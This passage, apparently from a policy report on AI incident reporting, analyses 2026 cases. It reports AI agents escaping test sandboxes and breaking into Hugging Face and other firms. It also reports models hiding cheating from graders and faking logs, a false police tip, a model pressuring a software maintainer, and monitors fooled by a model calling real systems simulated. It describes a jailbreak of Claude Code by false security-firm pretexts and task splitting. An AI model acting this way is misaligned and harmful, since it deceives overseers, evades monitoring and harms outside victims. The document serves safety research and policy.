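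The incident therefore provides little evidence about the tier that protects OpenAI's customers and much more about the safeguards for internal testing. Agents defeated the isolation around the test environment at least three times in about six weeks, on 26 May, 26 June and 8 July. The first two were near misses, and no law required OpenAI to report them.

Employees had seen agents using the shared notes in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why this mattered. A researcher estimating OpenAI's detection rate would have to decide whether an incident counts as detected when one team sees it or only when someone with the authority to stop it understands it.

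If a database recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026, intrusion into another company", a researcher would probably count this as a failure of Sol's customer tier and divide it by the hours that customers had used the model. But the incident came from the test environment, so the resulting rate would describe neither testing nor ordinary use. The prototype would cause a different problem because it never had a customer tier.

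#### The tests OpenAI ran afterwards

OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the intrusion, based partly on tests it ran afterward. In preliminary experiments, the production system prompt and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI attributes this to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage of the report and to the set-up of Codex, its coding agent, in another, so it is unclear which customers the figure applies to. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

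A hundredfold drop per agent would not necessarily produce a hundredfold drop in incidents. Suppose that a test uses 1,000 independent agents, and that the chance of any one of them attacking an outside system falls from 10% to 0.1%. The expected number of attackers falls from 100 to one, but the chance of at least one attack is still about 63%:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

One attacking agent may be enough to cause a breach, since these agents shared credentials and techniques. A safeguard tier that protects well against a single agent in a customer's account could still be too weak for a test with a thousand agents.

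Outsiders have done little checking of the safeguards themselves. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings. But according to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how effective the safeguards related to the incident were. The two groups also looked at only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first escapes in May.

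### Whether the American laws required a report

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, is the only one that could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined this category in July and found each element uncertain. OpenAI's technical report has since changed part of that assessment.

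**Deceptive techniques against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring.** In July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks. OpenAI later found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide their cheating from the evaluator. The models wrote openly about this deception in their reasoning. METR also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

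The deception element is probably met, though a court could disagree. The law covers deception used "to subvert" monitoring and does not clearly require the attempt to succeed, and a grader that looks for cheating is a form of monitoring in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could reply that the models were trying to fool automated graders, and that there was little sign they tried to mislead human reviewers. It also found that none of the attempts it observed to change records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on.

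Under California's law, an incident counts only if the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met, because ExploitGym tests hacking and OpenAI did not design it to make models deceive the company or attack a real business. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that.

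Arnold and Llerena considered "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest element to satisfy. The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Greater hacking ability raises the possible harm, but so do most improvements in AI models.

OpenAI's own conclusions make the case for a report stronger than it was in July. The company called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" and expects attackers to build similar groups of agents. But the legal test is whether the manner of the deception demonstrates the risk. Hiding a stolen test answer from a grader shows much less about catastrophic risk than breaking into 41 production workers, so on this reading the break-in might not count, even though it is the most alarming part of the incident.

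Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said at the hearing on 10 August that the Office considered the intrusion below the threshold, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its evidence of deception, although the Office may have known more than the public did. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

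If a report had been due, the deadline would also have been uncertain. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July, which would give a deadline of 4 August. But if it recognised the deception only during its later review, it could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until then.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the same arguments would apply to their shared definition. New York's broader bill of June 2025 would have made a report much more likely. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident too.

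### Arnold and Llerena's critique of the thresholds

Arnold and Llerena object that the fourth category requires a company to settle difficult questions before it has to report anything. It often takes an investigation to establish whether an agent deceived its developer or revealed a greater risk to the public, and incident reports are supposed to produce that information. The Hugging Face case supports this objection, since the best evidence of deception appeared five weeks after OpenAI first disclosed the intrusion.

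They also think the harm thresholds exclude the most useful reports. If an incident kills or injures many people, the government will hear about it anyway. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They want the duty to report to depend on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or involved the failure of a safety measure.

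As a legal test, "likely to change our understanding" would be nearly as hard to apply as "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company that had long expected its agents to escape could argue that an escape did not change its understanding. A rule requiring reports of failed safety measures would be easier to apply and would provide better data on safeguard tiers. OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had compromised an internal service, before it knew anything about deception or Hugging Face.

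The usual objection to a wider definition is that it would give officials more reports than they can handle and distract companies during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena answer that a wide definition is reasonable when each report is short, and that a developer could send a simple notice first and the details after resolving the event. They would also let agencies adjust the rules as they learn which events matter, and investigate when a report has too little detail.

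The details they listed as missing in July included how far the models' safeguards differed from those on publicly deployed models, that is, which safeguard tier was in force. They also asked about earlier warnings and the delay before detection, and OpenAI answered both questions in its technical report. There had been warnings since May, and eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert on 19 July. None of the three states' laws specifically requires a developer to report these facts.

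### Whether the EU required a report

#### Harm and the cybersecurity deadline

Nobody was killed or hurt, and there is no sign of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An infringement of fundamental rights is possible but unproven. KQED reported in July that it was unclear whether customers' or partners' data had been taken, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had copied material from private datasets. If that material included personal data, the intrusion might have violated European data protection law.

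An attack that compromised a company's servers and copied its private code fits most naturally under serious harm to property. Someone still has to decide whether copying data harms property and whether the harm was serious enough.

The intrusion fits the Code of Practice better. It was clearly a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense, and the Code gives signatories five days to report one. OpenAI learned of its models' probable involvement on 20 July, so its initial report would have been due by 25 July. But the Act's definition of a serious incident prevails over the Code's, so the Code's deadline does not settle whether the breach was a serious incident.

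#### Unreleased models

Küsters, an analyst at the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting duty. Küsters's reasons are that the EU AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that Article 55 is tied to models already on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 115 of the Act and the conclusion of Bastians and Herbosch, both discussed earlier, support the opposite view.

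These arguments mostly concern the prototype, however. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, and OpenAI found that one Sol agent had run code on a Hugging Face production worker and another had copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. If Sol was on the EU market by then, the exclusion for testing before release would not cover it. The test copies had fewer safeguards than the commercial ones, but under the Code, versions with different safeguards are still versions of the same model.

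OpenAI's duty to report may therefore depend on the model that did less of the damage. If the company had tested only the prototype, it could more easily have left the same intrusion unreported. The distinction makes little sense for studying safeguards, because both models escaped from the same environment.

Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to a news report carried by Euronext. OpenAI also filed the formal report described earlier. Bot Mutiny notes that the AI Office later requested information about both incidents. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents that occur during tests before release, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism.

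The AI Office may now hold details that California does not. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements, so American officials could in principle learn about an American company's incident from the Commission.

### The record from public documents

The table fills in the record using only what the companies and their investigators voluntarily disclosed. The last column shows what SB 53 would have required if OpenAI had owed California a report.

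| Field | Entry | Voluntary source | Required in a California report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Escape by 8 July; intrusion from 11 to 13 July | OpenAI, August | Yes |
| Model version | Unnamed research prototype; GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, July | No |
| Tier in force | Internal testing: classifiers off, refusals reduced, sandbox on | OpenAI, July and August | Only that the use was internal |
| Hazard | Autonomous cyberattack on an outside company | Hugging Face and OpenAI, July | In general terms |
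| Safeguard failed or absent | Sandbox and network controls failed; most production safeguards absent | OpenAI, July and August | No |
| Severity | Major intrusion at one company; no reported injuries | OpenAI, July and August | In general terms |
| Exposure | Unknown | None | No |

These details emerged gradually. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had yet disclosed the exact date of the attack. Within days, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) described on 29 July. The fields California requires in incident reports would have added nothing to what the public knew by the end of August, and alone they would not have identified the safeguards.

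OpenAI has not published how many agents it ran in this environment, or for how many hours, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate for the sandbox. If all 700 attackers were among the 1,200 agents that found the shared notes, 58% of those agents joined the attack. But this percentage does not measure how likely an agent was to find the notes.

Even a total number of agent hours would hide an important difference between tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

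(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A developer that gave its agents fewer impossible tasks might see far fewer escapes from an identical sandbox. Exposure should therefore be broken down, at least roughly, by the kind of work the agents were doing.

The public record could also support counting one incident (the intrusion), three (the failures of isolation) or 700 (the attacking agents). The agents did not act independently, because one agent's discovery helped the others, so treating them as 700 separate failures would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The three failures are probably the most useful count for judging the sandbox, since OpenAI changed its defences between the second and the third.

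### Disclosure without a mandate

A defender of the current laws could say that the public learned about the incident anyway. OpenAI announced its models' role one day after discovering it, and its technical report contains far more than any state requires. A legal duty to report might have produced a shorter, more cautious document written mainly by lawyers.

But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server among the traces, so OpenAI had good reason to expect to be identified. The earlier escapes are a better test of voluntary disclosure, since no outsider had connected them to OpenAI. The company told the software's vendor about a vulnerability on 6 July, but did not describe the May and June escapes publicly until after the intrusion. It has sometimes been more forthcoming. KQED reports that on 20 July the company disclosed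 a separate sandbox escape by another unreleased model.

KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that "decided not to mention it", a question nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed such failures. The others may have disclosed none because their sandboxes worked, because nobody noticed an escape, or because someone noticed and kept quiet. One published incident could be the only one that happened, or it could equally be one of ten, if companies detect half of their incidents and publish a fifth of those they detect (10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1).

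Voluntary disclosure can also hurt the companies that do it. Arnold and Llerena warn that open companies will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, and OpenAI has since faced a state investigation and demands for records from members of Congress. A competitor with a similar incident and no outside victim might reasonably stay silent. A legal duty to report would make it an offence to conceal a known escape, though it would not uncover escapes that nobody noticed.

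## Test incidents that developers disclosed voluntarily in 2026

After OpenAI announced its models' role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It began on 23 July 2026 and by the next day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Meta and Google had also disclosed test incidents by the end of September. Probably no law compelled these disclosures, but some include facts that the mandatory reports lack, such as the safeguards in force and the number of test runs.

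### Anthropic's log searches

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a first search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents came from six runs of capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

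- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and it then entered a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had detected the activity.

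The first search also missed a January test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, when it came across another set of tests with internet access while gathering transcripts for an independent review by METR.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how reliable the search is. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20 (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05).

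#### Two denominators for the same incidents

Log searches are a promising source of exposure figures because the developer has to count the runs in order to search them. Anthropic's two searches give very different rates:

6 runs / 141,006 runs ≈ 1 in 23,500

7 runs / 481,000,000 transcripts ≈ 1 in 69 million

The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, although the two searches found almost the same incidents. The wider search added mostly transcripts in which a break-in was very unlikely, so its total reflects the breadth of Anthropic's search more than the risk of the tests. The narrower total better measures exposure for hacking tests, but it does not isolate the runs in which the internet connection was open. The rate for those runs alone could be much higher.

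Both totals also count short and long runs equally. Each of the seven runs that led to incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If most of the others were much shorter, a rate per hour would show a smaller risk for long tasks than a rate per run does.

#### Safeguards that were off

The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to released models, but they had their usual safety training. As with the Hugging Face intrusion, the incidents are therefore evidence about that training and how well the tests were isolated, not about the customer tier as a whole.

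Anthropic later tested whether other safeguards would have caught the three incidents from its July report:

| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions in real time | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5, a released model | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
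| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

In the last result, the monitor classified the activity as causing no real harm because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. If a developer relied on such monitors, its detection rate would be lowest for the models that were best at explaining away evidence of harm, and those models would look safer than they were in any comparison.

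#### Changes between July and September

Anthropic's account of the incidents changed as it learned more. In July, it considered the incidents mainly operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions. The September account added that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

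A developer that had to report to California within 15 days of discovering an incident could have sent the July version and never corrected it. Anthropic published the corrected version 47 days after finding the first incidents.

### A false police tip and a missing filter

Anthropic has also disclosed less serious events, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and reaching data that was behind a fee. Some of the events involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

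On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly selected webpages (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026), so the incident is evidence of a gap in the instructions. The police system marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

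In another disclosure, Anthropic said that contractors who rate its models' answers had held 133 million conversations without the biological weapons filters that should have been running, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that other problems of this kind remained undetected.

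Anyone who relied on the announced tier would have counted those 133 million conversations as exposure under the filters.

### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI tests frontier models before and after release. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the total number of runs, 122 across seven models, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs involved.

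| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

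AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The sandbox around its own systems was on, and no agent tried to break out of it. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the test. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The attack on the software project was a near miss, stopped by a barrier that belonged to neither the developer nor AISI. Recording it as a success for a safeguard tier would overstate how well that tier worked.

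The shares in the table are less precise than they look, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made it appear to the agent that the task had no permitted solution. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs, but most came from one line of activity by one agent, so the count could reasonably be 1, 10 or 19.

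### AISI's replays

AISI then recreated the situation in simulations, which provide a different kind of evidence. An incident happens once, under whatever conditions applied at the time, whereas researchers running a simulation can choose the conditions, repeat the scenario as often as they like, and know exactly how many times they ran it.

In the first of two experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the original task just before the attack on the software project. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include between zero and 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels of information. The models continued the attack, or prepared to, in 42% of all runs.

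Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs with the most information, even though it usually acknowledged, when researchers asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate under that instruction could be from about 3% to 31%.

The second experiment tested whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. The researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and ran each of eight models on every challenge two to five times. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

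| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking, from the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
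| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8's rate is probably also too low, because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

#### What the models knew about the test

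Some models could tell that they were in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It might behave better if it thought the targets were real, in which case 32% is an overestimate.

Recognising a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) could have the opposite effect. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test. Even when the number of runs in a replay is known exactly, the replay may not measure how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

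The design of the scenario makes a large difference too. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. AISI's figures were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was the worst of the three in both sets of experiments, but Anthropic's rates for the two newer models were at least 30 times AISI's. Anthropic's exercise could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, which may explain part of the gap. Random variation explains very little of it, because both of AISI's figures come from hundreds of runs.

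#### From a replay to ordinary use

Few customers ask a model to hack into a network, let it fail repeatedly and leave it running with the classifiers off. A forecast for ordinary use would need at least three more figures:

expected incidents = tasks × share of tasks like the scenario × attack rate in the scenario × share of attacks that pass the safeguards

Suppose that customers give Mythos 5 ten million tasks, that one in 100,000 resembles the scenario, and that the safeguards miss one attack in 20. The model would then attempt 60 attacks, and three would get through:

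10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 3

The replay provides only the 60% figure. If one task in a million resembled the scenario, the expected number would fall to 0.3. Usage logs could provide the first two figures, and tests with the safeguards on could provide the last.

AISI kept the classifiers off, so its results compare models, not safeguard tiers. An Anthropic experiment comes closer to comparing safeguards because it varied a protective instruction and kept the model the same. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident from a point near the harmful actions and reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, in 40% when the reminder was three turns old, and in none without a reminder. A tier that relies on an instruction at the start of a long task may therefore protect much less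 than it would in a short test.

### Richer reports, but unreliable counts

The best voluntary disclosures are much more useful for calibration than the four-field reports that California and New York require. Anthropic and AISI identified most of the models, listed the safeguards that were off, explained what had gone wrong and gave the number of runs, which even the EU Code does not require. Both organisations also followed their first accounts with deeper investigations, and Anthropic published a full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.

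This detail comes from organisations that chose to look for incidents. Anthropic's public count of such incidents was zero on 22 July and four by 9 September, although all four had happened before 22 July. A ranking of companies by public count would have changed between those dates because of a log search. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in the summer of 2026, even though one incident dates from January and another from April.

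Järviniemi and colleagues cite a disclosure by Meta in August about an outside company's test of its model Muse Spark 1.1, and one by Google in September that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Comparing these cases with Anthropic's four is not a sound way to rank the companies, because the number of incidents a company finds depends on how much it searches. Anthropic found its four by searching 481 million transcripts, and a company that searched a thousandth as many might have found none of its own incidents.

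The organisations also count different things. Anthropic's four incidents are successful break-ins, while AISI's 19 actions include failed attempts. Anthropic counted four attacks on one company as a single incident, but another developer might have reported four incidents. Anthropic has promised clear criteria for what it will report and when. If it keeps to them and describes how it searched each time, its figures should become comparable from year to year, though not with those of a company that used other criteria.

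A legal duty to search could remove some of this difference, particularly if developers had to report how many runs they searched even when they found nothing. If a developer searched 100,000 runs and found no incidents, the rate would probably be below 3 in 100,000, provided that the search would have caught any that occurred. Without such a duty, a company gains little from searching, since it can only add to its public count of incidents.

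Using the same tester for different developers' models avoids much of the bias in voluntary disclosure. AISI ran Mythos 5 and Sol on the same two tests and reviewed both sets of runs itself, so the gap between 9 in 43 and 1 in 35 did not depend on how willing either developer was to look for incidents or publish them. AISI could compare the tiers in the same way by repeating its 100 scenarios with each company's release safeguards switched on.

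## Misuse of deployed models: company threat reports

The test incidents of 2026 mostly provide evidence about sandboxes and safety training, because developers or testers had switched off many of the safeguards that customers get. Evidence about customer safeguards has to come from released models. Much of the public record of how those models are misused is in threat reports, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe operations they found and stopped.

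### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

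Human operators chose the targets. Claude then searched for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, collected credentials and sorted stolen data, doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators intervened at a few points, for example to approve an exploit or decide which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

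The operators bypassed Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic noticed the campaign because it went on for so long, then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. The company did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran before Anthropic detected it.

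Anthropic did not name the model version or the safeguard tier in force. Claude Code can run several models, so the product name does not identify which one was used. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later gave the campaign Anthropic's maximum risk score of 100 but did not name the model either.

### A tier built for a different hazard

The model could have been under either the ASL-2 or the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. All its earlier models had the baseline ASL-2 protections. The table shows what can be learned from the campaign about each safeguard.

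| Safeguard | Hazard it addressed | Evidence from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 refusal training | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | None |
| ASL-3 classifiers | The same weapons | None |
| ASL-3 security controls | Theft of model weights | None |
| General safety training | Harmful requests of any kind | The operators got round it |
| Account monitoring | Misuse of any kind | Caught the campaign, but too late to prevent every intrusion |

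Anthropic stated at the launch that the ASL-3 deployment measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A footnote quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects such statements, limits the initial focus to biological weapons. So even if the attackers used Opus 4, their success was not a failure of the ASL-3 classifiers. A database that listed the campaign under "ASL-3" without stating the type of misuse would make that tier look worse than the evidence justifies.

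A similar campaign today could be a fair test of safeguard tiers. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have real-time safeguards that block prohibited activity such as ransomware development. Defenders who need riskier functions can apply for access through a verification programme.

Much other recorded misuse has no matching safeguard tier. Most of the case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) involve scams or covert influence operations, which the company's capability thresholds do not cover. Finding more of these cases will reveal little about its safeguards against biological weapons.

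A safeguard may cover only some of the hazards within a field. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins. The biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. If an incident record gave the hazard only as "biology", a reader could mistake these cases for classifier failures.

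### Whether the campaign would be reportable today

The case would meet the EU's definition only if the data theft caused one of the listed harms. Anthropic described no deaths, injuries or disruption of critical infrastructure, but the attackers took user credentials and proprietary information, which could arguably count as serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations. The rest of the definition is easier to meet than in the Hugging Face case, because the attackers used a released product and the definition includes indirect harm.

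If the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied from the day of detection, it would have passed halfway through Anthropic's investigation. The EU's reporting duty was already in force at the time. Anthropic wrote that it had notified "relevant authorities" but did not identify them.

California would almost certainly not require a report, and neither would New York or Illinois when their laws take effect in January. The deciding factor is the severity of the harm, since nobody is known to have been hurt and no known loss approaches $1 billion. The operators' deception of Claude does not fall under the deception category, which would require Claude to have deceived Anthropic.

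Even a much more destructive campaign might not qualify. For cyberattacks, the definition of catastrophic risk requires that the model act without meaningful human oversight, and these operators approved the main steps. Lawyers would have to argue over whether an attacker's few minutes of review count as meaningful oversight. If they do, a hacker could take an attack outside the law's definition by supervising it more closely, which would be an odd result.

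### Establishing that a model contributed

A developer can see its model's inputs and outputs, but usually not what happens afterwards on a victim's network. In the espionage case, the logs overstated the attackers' success because Claude sometimes wrote that it had obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. The logs probably also missed some of the harm, because the group appears to have passed its access to other teams.

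Luck can determine what a developer learns about the outcome of misuse. Anthropic's September report describes engineers in Yemen who used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The company learned of an apparently failed test launch when the engineers came back within hours to ask Claude why it had failed. They would have had less reason to mention a successful launch.

Outsiders may not know which model was involved. Anthropic found that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. In another case, a reseller sold access to "Claude" but supplied a different model. A police report that relied on the product's name could therefore name the wrong company. When an attacker uses a stolen access key, the activity appears under the account of the key's owner. If safeguards vary by account, the attacker may also get the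 safeguard tier meant for that owner.

Many operations also use models from more than one developer, so each developer has only part of the record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more of the groups OpenAI stopped appeared to be using several AI models.

Complete logs would still leave the question of how much difference the model made:

share due to the model = (intrusions with the model − intrusions expected without it) / intrusions with the model

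If a group broke into five organisations with Claude's help and would have broken into three anyway, the share of break-ins attributable to Claude's help is (5 − 3) / 5, or 40%. Nobody can observe how many break-ins would have happened without Claude, so investigators have to estimate that number from the group's earlier record or from similar groups without AI. An indirect link is enough under the EU's definition, while California's requires a material contribution to a catastrophic harm.

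Google is better placed than most developers to link an attacker's use of a model to the resulting attack. The May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, draws on activity in Google's Gemini models and on investigations at victims' organisations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. That month, Google announced that it had found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability, and that it believes AI helped develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. This near miss is evidence about a safeguard tier only if someone can establish which model helped write the exploit.

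### What the 2026 reports count

The largest set of cases comes from Guru and colleagues, who analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques used, so 832 is not the total number of bans. They break the accounts down by risk score, technique and product, but not by model or safeguard. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

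Their risk score could help measure severity, which a usable incident record needs to include. It gives up to 35 points for the threat the user poses, 35 for what the model and product make possible, and 30 for impact. But the impact points cover both actual and potential consequences, so a near miss and a harmful attack can get the same score.

OpenAI tends to count campaigns or groups of accounts. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, covers two groups of accounts, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers one. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian and an Iranian campaign in October. Campaigns can differ greatly in size. One attempt to copy OpenAI's models involved more than 15,000 accounts,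 according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Google's summary of its February report (Google, 2026) mentions disabled accounts and "frequent" attempts to copy models, which is too vague to calculate a rate from.

#### A partial breakdown by model

Anthropic's September report comes closest to a breakdown by tier. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from cyberattacks to fraud. All the misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), also involved the more capable and better protected Fable or Mythos models.

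It is tempting to credit the stronger safeguards, but the result depends on how much people used each model. Suppose that a report describes 40 independent cases and that the better protected models account for 1% of use. Even if their safeguards made no difference, there would be a 67% chance that none of the cases involved them:

0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

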